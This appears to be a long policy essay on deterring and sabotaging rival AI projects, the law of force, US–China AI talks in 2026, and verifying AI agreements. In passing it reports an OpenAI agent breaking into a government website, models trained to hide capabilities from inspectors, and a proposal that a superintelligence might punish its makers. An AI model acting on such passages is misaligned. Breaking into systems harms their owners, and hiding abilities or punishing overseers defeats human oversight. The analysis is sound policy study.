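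Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the race itself pushes rivals towards open conflict, because advances in AI could upset the balance of power. Katzke and Futerman (2024) lend this some support in *The Manhattan Trap*. They say the usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that, on the same assumptions, other states would have strong reasons to stop the United States by force.

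Even those who blame the race disagree about what makes it dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in the collection she wrote with Miles Brundage and colleagues, thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the problem is speed, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The delay MAIM causes is worth having if Brundage is right, but if Kreps is right, it could make matters worse by prolonging the uncertain period.

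In Root's basic game-theoretic model, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. This partly supports MAIM's proponents, suggesting that rivals would interfere with one another even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But Root also finds that pre-emptive strikes make the situation less stable, as MAIM's critics fear.

The two explanations make different predictions. If the threat is the cause, a government that announces a policy of sabotage should provoke more attacks, or more preparations for them, than one that develops AI at the same pace without such an announcement. If the race is the cause, preparations should increase as one country pulls ahead and decrease when the gap closes, whatever either government has announced.

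History is unlikely to provide a clean test of these predictions, because governments will probably adopt such policies just when the race is getting tighter. Researchers could instead run exercises in which they randomly assign groups of players to either a close race or one with a clear leader, and tell half the groups in each kind of race that both governments have adopted MAIM. If the groups with MAIM attacked more often or earlier in both kinds of race, that would support Rehman and his colleagues. If only the size of the lead made a difference, that would support Hendrycks and his colleagues.

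The evidence so far suggests that fear of a rival's success can be enough to create a motive to attack. Kennedy considered attacking China's programme though no doctrine called for it, and the Two Moonshots players became more aggressive because of what they believed about AI. Neither case shows whether an open threat would have led to an earlier attack.

### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they act in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also use force just before an attack. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming", with no time to deliberate.

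Training an AI model would almost never meet that test. Mueller says that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually isn't. According to a later RAND study, American leaders took a broader view after the attacks of September 2001 and promised to strike potential enemies before those enemies attacked. Most other governments did not accept this as a general right. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak, which Yudkowsky cites as a precedent for bombing data centres. A state that acted because it feared a runaway AI would kill everyone might plead necessity, but international law does not accept necessity as an excuse for aggression.

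Milder sabotage is harder to classify. Most lawyers would treat a cyberattack as a use of force if it did as much damage as a bomb, for example by starting a fire that destroyed a data centre. Slowing a training run probably would not qualify, though it could still violate the victim's sovereignty. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying. Spying and mild sabotage are therefore legally much safer than missile strikes, but a state that relied on missiles as a deterrent would be threatening something unlawful.

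Once fighting starts, a separate set of rules protects civilians, no matter which side was right to go to war. Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only military objectives. A building counts as one if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that runs targeting software for an army would probably qualify, but one that trains a commercial chatbot probably would not. The chance that the chatbot's successor will help to design weapons is a weak basis for attacking the data centre.

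Many data centres do both civilian and military work. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, argues that a site can no longer count as neutral once some of its work has military significance. Even when a site has a military customer, an attacker must obey the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. That harm would include technicians killed on the site, and arguably harm to patients elsewhere whose hospital lost its records. An advantage that depends on how AI develops over several years is hard to describe as concrete and direct.

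Attackers must also check their targets and choose methods that spare civilians where they can. A state that could stop the military work by cutting one cable would struggle to justify bombing the building. Defenders have a legal duty to avoid placing military objectives in densely populated areas as far as feasible, and the proposal for remote data centres is consistent with that duty.

Lawyers disagree about whether data counts as a civilian object. If it doesn't, erasing a model's weights without damaging any equipment might not legally count as an "attack".

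### Data centres on someone else's territory

American companies are also building large AI data centres abroad, including in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) traces the risks to a site's location, owner, workload and host country. All of these would affect how a war might start. A site in the Gulf is within range of more enemies than one in Indiana. Its American owner may want the US government to protect it, while the host government controls the surrounding airspace and has its own relations with the attacker.

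An attacker could badly misjudge how the United States would respond to the bombing of an American company's data centre in the Emirates. It might think this less dangerous than bombing one in the United States, and the law partly supports that view. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice found that an attack on a ship with American owners but no American flag was not in itself an attack on the United States. By the same reasoning, a strike on an Amazon building in the Emirates would be an attack on the Emirates, which could defend itself and ask its allies for help. But the American government might retaliate anyway, especially if Americans had died or the site was training an important model.

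Observatorio Global UDLAP, summarizing the Brookings analysis, warns that building abroad can create dependencies that are costly and hard to reverse. It calls for governments to assess each host country before companies commit their most advanced training to it. Governments would also have to address the domestic capacity shortage that makes foreign sites attractive.

In November 2026, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. According to WFTV, he had not yet told his staff about the idea, and about three-quarters of voters in that month's elections opposed a new data centre in their own community. If companies moved their largest data centres to the United States, fewer states could bomb them, but any state that did would be attacking American territory.

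## Forcing a rival to stop or accept inspection

Frontier developers are already training the systems their rivals fear, so most threats against them would be compellence, an attempt to make them change course. A government might demand that a rival suspend its large training runs, close a data centre or let inspectors in. The rival would have to comply visibly enough for the government to call off its attack.

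Even a warning never to begin an intelligence recursion could turn into compellence, because the recursion would probably have been going on for weeks before a rival was confident enough to complain. The rival would then be demanding that it stop.

### Stopping on demand

The problem Schelling described with deadlines gets worse when a project moves fast. If a training run has ten weeks left, a demand to stop within three months lets the developer finish it. A two-day deadline may be impossible to meet, because the government has to find out what the company is doing, confirm that it has the legal power to intervene, and give the order.

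The demand is also hard to define. A developer could suspend a training run and resume it later from the latest saved copy, so a rival would probably want the weights erased too. In 1962, Soviet ships carried the missiles home from Cuba with the covers pulled back, and American crews counted them. A developer has no similar way to show that it has erased every copy of the weights.

Giving in would embarrass either government. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, so he could hardly close an American laboratory because China told him to. A private demand is easier to meet, and a government could present a pause as its own response to an accident. The Cuban missile crisis, one of the best-known successes of compellence, was partly a trade. Kennedy helped Khrushchev back down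 by promising publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### How often military threats succeed

"Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001" (Todd Sechser, 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state used a military threat to demand that another change its behaviour. The targets gave in about 40 per cent of the time. "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail" (Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2013) counted a threat as successful only if the target gave in without heavy fighting. By that stricter test, threats from nuclear powers succeeded about 20 per cent of the time and threats from other states about 32 per cent.

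Those threats may have failed because nuclear powers made harder demands, rather than because they had nuclear weapons. But the figures give little support to the idea that a strong state can make others comply. One reason, Sechser suggests in "Goliath's Curse" (2010), is that a target that yields to a very powerful state can expect further demands, so it may resist the first one to discourage the rest.

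These rates are a poor guide to the odds for AI. Governments often make open threats only after quiet pressure has failed, which lowers the rates by leaving the more stubborn targets in the data. But they also avoid threats that they expect to fail, which raises the rates. The rates also do not prove that compellence is harder than deterrence. Successful deterrence often leaves no trace, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for it.

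Sechser's cases also mostly involved demands that were easier to check. A state can usually see whether an army has left a disputed province, but an AI developer could close one site in public and continue its work at another, so Sechser's figures may be too encouraging.

### Demanding inspection without proof

A government that cannot tell whether its rival has stopped will want to inspect the rival's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage "gives states the leverage" to insist on inspections. In his analysis for MIRI, Abecassis argues that this is circular, because only an inspection would reveal the violation to be punished.

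The problem is circular if a state attacks only when it has proof, because the threat of attack then gives developers no reason to admit inspectors. A developer that secretly breaks the rules is safe as long as it keeps inspectors out, while one that obeys them is safe anyway and has no reason to expose its trade secrets.

However, a state that will attack on suspicion gives honest developers a reason to open up. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspected sites, analysts wrongly flagged a tenth of the innocent ones. Their owners could clear them by letting inspectors in, which the owner of a guilty site could not do. Crude espionage might therefore be enough to start inspections, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, but only if the rival's threat to attack without proof is credible.

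A state could also make refusing inspection the trigger, since anyone can see whether a government has turned inspectors away. A refusal is weaker evidence of forbidden work when more innocent owners also refuse. Suppose 30 of 100 suspected sites host forbidden work, and all 30 refuse inspection. If a fifth of the other 70 refuse to protect commercial secrets, then 30 of the 44 refusals, or 68 per cent, come from sites doing forbidden work. If half of the 70 refuse, the share falls to 46 per cent, and an attack on a site that refused is more likely than not to hit an innocent one.

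Iraq faced a demand of this kind in November 2002. The UN Security Council gave it a final opportunity to cooperate with weapons inspectors while American forces gathered nearby, and inspections resumed within three weeks. Nobody had to prove where Iraq was hiding weapons before making the demand. The inspectors found no stockpiles of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003.

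So a threat can get inspectors in without proof of a violation. But Iraq was weak, isolated and without nuclear weapons, and its government itself was under threat. Neither the United States nor China could put the other in that position without risking a nuclear war. A government deciding whether to admit foreign inspectors might also remember that Iraq admitted them and was invaded anyway.

#### Threatening something else

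Abecassis's own solution to this circular problem is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI. The threatening state would not need to know where the forbidden work was, or even whether there was any. But the threat would deter by punishment instead of denial, so it would be more likely to start a wider conflict.

Abecassis adds that transparency obtained by coercion would need the utmost scrutiny. A state that accepts inspection under threat has a strong incentive to prepare a few sites for inspectors and move its sensitive work elsewhere. The state that made the threat might then overestimate its own safety.

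Trade restrictions are a less dangerous way to apply pressure. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals required for many high-technology products. It suspended them about a month later under a truce in which the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export restriction. Economic pressure between these two countries can evidently produce a bargain, but both had to make concessions, and neither had to let inspectors into its most valuable companies.

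The threat of withholding American chips from China may be weakening. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, while it develops its own. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, access to better chips would still be valuable to China, and the United States could offer it as a reward for accepting inspections. But better chips would also help China build the systems that worry the United States.

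### What a state gets for complying

A state that halts AI development while its rival continues loses whatever its own project might have brought, and the rival's system may still dominate it or escape control. Threats alone cannot fix this, because harsher punishment for refusing does not make it safe to comply.

Other governments remember Libya as a warning. In 2003 it agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's government said that the earlier deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. NATO intervened in response to a civil war that nobody had foreseen in 2003. Still, the governments that had welcomed Libya's disarmament had no way to bind their successors, or even themselves, eight years later.

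A decisive strategic advantage would make such promises even harder to believe, which is another instance of Fearon's commitment problem. The proposed remedies are meant either to stop anyone from gaining that advantage or to change what happens if someone does.

#### Mutual limits

If both states stop the same work, neither has to trust the other with a monopoly. They can also stop in stages, for example by each taking a tenth of its largest clusters out of use every month and checking the other before continuing. A state that is cheated in the third month would have given up 30 per cent of its largest clusters and could turn back, whereas one that closed everything on the first day would have lost much more.

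Equal cuts may not feel equal, though, because the state that is ahead gives up its lead and the one behind gives up its chance to catch up. An American government that thought it was winning would want more in return than China's agreement to the same cuts. It might accept a limit anyway if it feared losing control of AI, because the limit would protect it from its own developers as well as China's.

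#### Shared benefits

The follower's share might have to be large. In the earlier example from Tan's model, the follower needed about 45 per cent of the prize before the race slowed to the level that was best for both sides. Once one side has won, it could break a promise to give the other that much.

The leader could instead hand over something now, such as chips, shares in its companies or access to its best models. The rival would then not have to rely on the leader's future goodwill. But most of these would also help the rival compete, so the leader would have to give up part of its advantage to make its promise credible. MIRI wants more research on combining threats with inducements and assurances of shared benefits, but its analysis does not specify such an offer.

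#### Making the superintelligence enforce the deal

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes leaving punishment to the future AI. Governments and companies would agree publicly that anyone who broke an agreement on AI should lose more than they had gained by breaking it. This statement would be so widely known that a superintelligence would almost certainly learn of it during training. If the system shared ordinary human ideas about treachery, it would refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, and might punish them.

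This proposal is aimed at the commitment problem. No outsider could punish a state with a decisive advantage, but the AI system that gave it the advantage could. The proposal doesn't need new inspectors, new courts or universal membership. To deter a state from cheating, it is enough that the state worries its own system will take the agreement seriously. The limits on AI development would still have to come from other treaties. Manheim writes at one point that wide agreement about treachery would completely change the game, but he concludes more cautiously that it would shift incentives at least marginally away from the most dangerous outcomes.

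How well the threat deters depends heavily on how likely enforcement seems. If a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its own AI system will punish it for cheating, the punishment must be more than ten times as large as the gain for the government to expect to lose more than it gains on average. A developer could lower that chance by keeping the agreement out of the training data or by training the model to obey its owner regardless of what anyone had promised.

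Manheim replies that building a superintelligence that cared nothing for promises would be disastrous for its makers too, because they could not trust it. A government seeking dominance would probably disagree, since it wants an obedient system. It would also regard an AI that punished its creators as a loss of control. The better developers became at preventing loss of control, the less they would have to fear such punishment.

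### Strategies that rely less on threats

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the great powers would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would make restraint a formal doctrine, cooperate with China against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others. It would also watch foreign AI programmes closely and invest enough to keep from falling far behind.

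The largest part of Mazarr's plan is resilience. The United States would hide, disperse and defend its AI facilities, and prepare society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents by strengthening cybersecurity, infrastructure and disaster recovery. Mazarr admits that promises between the two countries would not be enough by themselves, because they trust each other so little. A resilient state would risk less by entering an agreement, because it could survive the other side breaking it.

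The plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries would need testing and factories would take time to build, so no country would suddenly gain mastery over the rest. He thinks a series of separate dangers from criminals, terrorists and misbehaving AI is more likely, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent those.

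METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace fits a gradual arrival better than a sudden one, but it also shows that steps can come faster. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold could change how both governments think. He also wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese projects while concealing parts of its own, but if China did the same, American intelligence would get worse and fear of a hidden breakthrough would grow.

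The AGI Rideout strategy from Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, similarly relies on resilience, but the United States would also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It would prepare to avoid strategic disaster however the technology develops, and keep as many choices open as it can. The strategy explicitly does not aim to win the race or slow it. It suits a government unsure whether AGI will bring a decisive advantage, because most of the preparations would be useful either way.

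A government can also threaten to retaliate against anyone who sabotages its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney propose this as an alternative to MAIM, and Mazarr includes a version of it because he thinks guaranteed retaliation is what kept the nuclear peace.

A developer's promise to retaliate if a rival attacks its AI project is ordinary deterrence. It avoids most of the difficulties of compellence because the rival can comply by doing nothing. The promise works best against a missile strike, whose source is obvious, and worst against covert interference with a training run. If it worked, the developer would lose the fear of attack that was supposed to make it slow down or admit inspectors.

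| Strategy | What the rival has to do | What reassures the rival | Effect on dangerous AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding a halt or inspection under threat of sabotage | Stop or open up, visibly | A promise that attacks will end | Slows it if the rival gives in |
| Mutual limits | Stop the same work as the other side | The other side has stopped too | Slows it on both sides if each can check |
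| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Refrain from attacking AI projects | A matching promise, and its own defences | Little direct effect |
| AGI Rideout | Refrain from AI-fuelled aggression | Nothing specific, though resilience lowers fear of a first strike | None intended |
| Retaliation against saboteurs | Leave the other side's projects alone | It suffers nothing if it does | May make racing safer for the developer |

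The last three strategies are meant mainly to prevent a war over AI, and they seem better suited to that than MAIM is. They would do much less to stop a state from building a system it could not control. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control, but under it, a state that thought its rival was about to lose control of a superintelligence would already have promised not to intervene. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger therefore has good reason to prefer mutual limits, however hard they are to arrange.

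### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The two governments have started to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to an official dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

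On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. That may have made agreement easier, but it set aside one of the few things the United States could trade for inspections.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two sides turned the proposal into an agreement to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. What the US calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI as a whole.

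Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the announcement did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. It is unclear whether an OpenAI agent breaking into a Chinese government website would have qualified if the channel had existed in June.

The next session was due in November. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI and to create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so the channel was apparently not yet working. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue opens") that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. By early December no news outlet seems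 to have reported that it took place, so the September session is the only one known to have happened.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

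The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither government had explained how it would work.

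Human control of military decisions might prevent the kind of accidental war in which an automated system mistakes a blackout for an invasion and retaliates, but it would not rule out sabotage. A president could personally approve a missile strike on a data centre without breaking the understanding, and a cyberattack that quietly slowed a training run might not count as a major military operation.

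Nothing announced so far limits training runs or intelligence recursion, gives either country access to the other's data centres, or commits either to leave the other's projects alone. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition and American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

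Contacts between the two armed forces have made steadier progress. Their officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and dangerous encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Work on a memorandum on preventing accidents is slow, partly because American officials disagree about it. These channels could help a government explain a misdirected attack, though nobody designed them for AI.

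Elbridge Colby, who runs policy at the Pentagon, said on 1 December that the United States did not want to strangle China or change its regime, but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. A Chinese leader would need this sort of assurance before agreeing to stop anything, but Colby did not say whether a favourable balance includes a permanent American lead in AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet within days, for the fourth time this year.

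## Checking that rivals comply

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Spies and satellites could supply some of it. Verification would add evidence that the inspected country agrees to show, such as its chip inventories, computing records and the inside of its data centres.

### What inspectors have to establish

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification lists three things governments would need to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, turn these questions into a procedure. The owner of a large data centre declares its chips and the work they did, and inspectors check four claims:

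- The declared work happened as described.
- That work kept to the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- The country has no large stock of undeclared chips.

If all four are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale, which Baker and colleagues take to mean thousands of chips running for months.

A government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent of secret data centres, it will build a secret data centre. The whole system then has about a 30 per cent chance of catching it, however good the other checks are.

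Hidden chips are probably the hardest problem, because inspectors have to show that there are none. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of them, nearly 40,000 would be missing, enough for a substantial secret training site.

### One data centre, from chip count to verdict

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10^25 operations, and a company declares a data centre with 20,000 chips. These numbers are invented, but the steps in the example come from Baker and colleagues and from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

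Inspectors first compare the declared serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, then look for a random sample of the chips in the racks. If the company has moved 1,000 chips to a secret site, a sample of 100 has a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors also compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

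For the next 90 days, the company keeps its code, training data and saved copies of the model private, but gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each file. Each commitment is a short string of characters that identifies the file without revealing its contents. If the company later changes the file, the string no longer matches.

At the end of the period, the company reports one training run of 8 × 10^24 operations, which is within the limit. It brings the files to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard. Software there checks the files against the commitments, then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the run to see whether the results roughly match. Suppose the records divide into 1,000 stretches. Repeating 30 of them uses 3 per cent of the original computing and has a 96 per cent chance of exposing a company that forged a tenth of its records. If the company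 forged only one stretch in 100, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

The inspectors also have to account for the rest of the computing. At about 400 trillion useful operations a second each, the chips could have done 62 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. In the same units, the company declares 8 for training and 50 for answering customers, and says it lost the rest to repairs and idle time. Power readings at the site should therefore correspond to about 58. But if the meters are accurate only to within 5 per cent, the true total could be as high as 61. The company could have used the extra 3 to secretly continue its declared run, which would bring the run to 11 and break the limit of 10. With meters accurate to 2 per cent, the run could have reached at most about 9.2, which is within the limit.

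Finally, software in the neutral data centre tests the finished model for forbidden abilities and reports only whether it passed.

If the company passes every test but the meters are the less accurate ones, the inspectors can't honestly say whether it complied. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate further, demand closer monitoring of that site, or ask for a temporary pause. The agreement could also allow partial penalties. Without such steps, the other government would have to choose between ignoring the discrepancy and accusing its rival of cheating.

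### The methods and how to evade them

| Method | What it can show | How a state might evade it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking and location checks | Who holds the chips, and where | Use smuggled or older chips that nobody registered | Tracking new chips is simpler than finding old ones |
| Records signed by the chips | Which code and data the chips processed | Break the chips' security | Current chips have a version, but secure new designs would take years |
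| Network monitoring | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Disguise the traffic or keep it where the monitor can't see it | Possibly months for simple devices, longer for the strongest |
| Partial re-running | Whether the declared run gives the claimed results | Forge records that reproduce correctly | Researchers still have to solve some technical problems |
| On-site inspection | What equipment a building contains | Work at a site the inspectors don't know about | Nuclear inspectors have done it for decades |
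| AI or software inspectors that report only a verdict | Whether a model passes agreed tests | Train the model to pass, or to hide what it can do | Small demonstrations exist |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about | Use a small, loyal team | Governments could start soon, with uncertain results |

A location check works by timing a chip's reply to a signal. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can't speed up the signal, but might be able to fool the check by copying the chip's digital identity to a device somewhere else.

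Signed records have a similar weakness. They reveal more than any other method about what a chip is doing, but the inspectors have to trust a chip that the suspect owns and may have made. Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about the security of today's chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024. Many of these flaws are in the hardware, so fixing them would require the owner to replace the chip. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

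Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this trouble, because both governments can inspect a simple device more thoroughly than an AI chip. They would need to inspect it thoroughly, since a device inside a rival's data centre could also be used for spying or sabotage.

An inspection that reports only pass or fail leaks very little about the model. Each result is one bit of information, so 1,000 results would reveal only 125 bytes, while a frontier model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. But the rival has to trust the test. The questions may also have to stay secret, because an owner who knows them can train the model to answer them. An AI inspector could investigate more flexibly than a fixed list of tests, but its makers would need to convince both sides that it was neither biased nor easy to fool.

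Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a violation when more people are involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, inspectors would have a 94 per cent chance of hearing about it. With a team of 20, that falls to 18 per cent. As AI takes over more of the research, a forbidden project will need fewer people, leaving fewer who might report it.

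Baker and colleagues would combine the methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three rely on technology and three on people, including national intelligence work. If each layer independently caught half of all violations, the six together would catch 98 per cent. But a secret data centre would have no power meters or network monitors, so several layers could fail together. One remedy is to build chips that block unapproved work wherever they are. Whoever controlled the approvals could then switch off a rival's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree first.

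### What governments could use now

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. That would be mid-2030 at the earliest, more than two years after OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher. In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack was still urging governments and companies to begin the work.

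Some of the tools already exist. Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, lets two parties run software they have both examined on their data without showing each other the data. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined did this with private data from several organisations. He thinks the technology is probably good enough for checking commercial models. But he isn't confident it would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it, which is a serious limitation for an agreement between the two countries.

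The two surveys differ somewhat on monitoring devices outside the chips. Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and install them in as little as several months of concentrated work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years. Baker and colleagues agree that outside devices are easier, but say the most capable network monitors would require changes to proprietary equipment next to the chips. Precise monitoring might also need one device per chip, or millions in total. A first version may be realistic within months, but a rival intelligence service would have a strong incentive to look for its flaws.

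### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a possible strict agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The agreement would therefore forbid new training on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

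Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed in the data-centre example, they would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to perform 10^22. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would search for existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until better monitoring hardware was ready.

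The agreement would also restrict research, because Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21, too few to need approval. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that approved training runs used only known methods. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so tracking them may be feasible, but proving that none of them has had a forbidden idea is probably the hardest part of verifying the agreement.

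Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That phrase could cover sabotage and military force, and Baker and colleagues explicitly include cyber and kinetic attacks among the possible responses to a serious violation. MIRI's plan would therefore keep MAIM's threat as a last resort, but use it to enforce a rule that both great powers had accepted.

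The response would have to be quick, because the coalition would leave existing chips in place. A country that expelled its inspectors and seized 100,000 H100s could complete a run 100 times over the limit in about a month. In the earlier example of a breakout, the rival needed two months to decide and another to attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen a breakout to a decade or more, but they chose the milder plan to preserve the safe uses of AI. They say the political will for even this plan does not yet exist, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

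### How verification changes the threat

Inspection would sharply reduce the number of attacks on innocent sites. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspected sites, intelligence analysts raised 135 alarms, of which only 40 were correct. Suppose inspectors visit all 135 sites, identify 90 per cent of the forbidden runs there, and wrongly condemn 2 per cent of the innocent sites. They would condemn 36 guilty sites and about two innocent ones, so 95 per cent of the sites they condemned would be guilty. Fourteen of the 50 forbidden runs would still go undetected, including the 10 that the analysts had missed.

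Inspections mainly help by assuring developers that they are unlikely to be attacked if they comply. If the rival attacked every site that failed inspection, rather than attacking on suspicion, the risk of attack would fall from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent for a developer that kept the rules, and from 80 per cent to 72 per cent for one that broke them.

Rivals could also get earlier warning if developers had to declare any large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. Daley (2026) examines such an agreement in *Proving the Negative*. It would not limit what anyone could train, but an undeclared large run would be a breach whatever the developer was training. That would give governments a clearer red line than "dangerous AI" does. Daley warns that the agreement might not attract a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first, since the warning would help its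 rivals catch up.

The two governments would also have agreed beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. A leader acting on a joint inspection report could persuade allies more easily than one relying on secret intelligence, and the accused government would find it harder to claim the evidence was fabricated. These arrangements would raise both the chance of detection and the chance of a response in the deterrence formula.

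### A map for the attacker

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state could use a rival's declarations of chip ownership to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk.

The reply is only partly convincing. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so confirming their locations reveals little. But a full declaration would also show where the developer kept its spare capacity, which it would need to recover from an attack. The superpowers could risk revealing their missile bases partly because each had submarines that the other could not find. An AI developer has no obvious equivalent, apart from hidden copies of its weights.

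Inspectors have helped attackers before. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq. American and British aircraft had bombed the country a few weeks earlier, and the military analyst William Arkin argued that what the inspectors had learned helped select the targets. A Chinese or American official deciding whether to admit inspectors would probably know this history.

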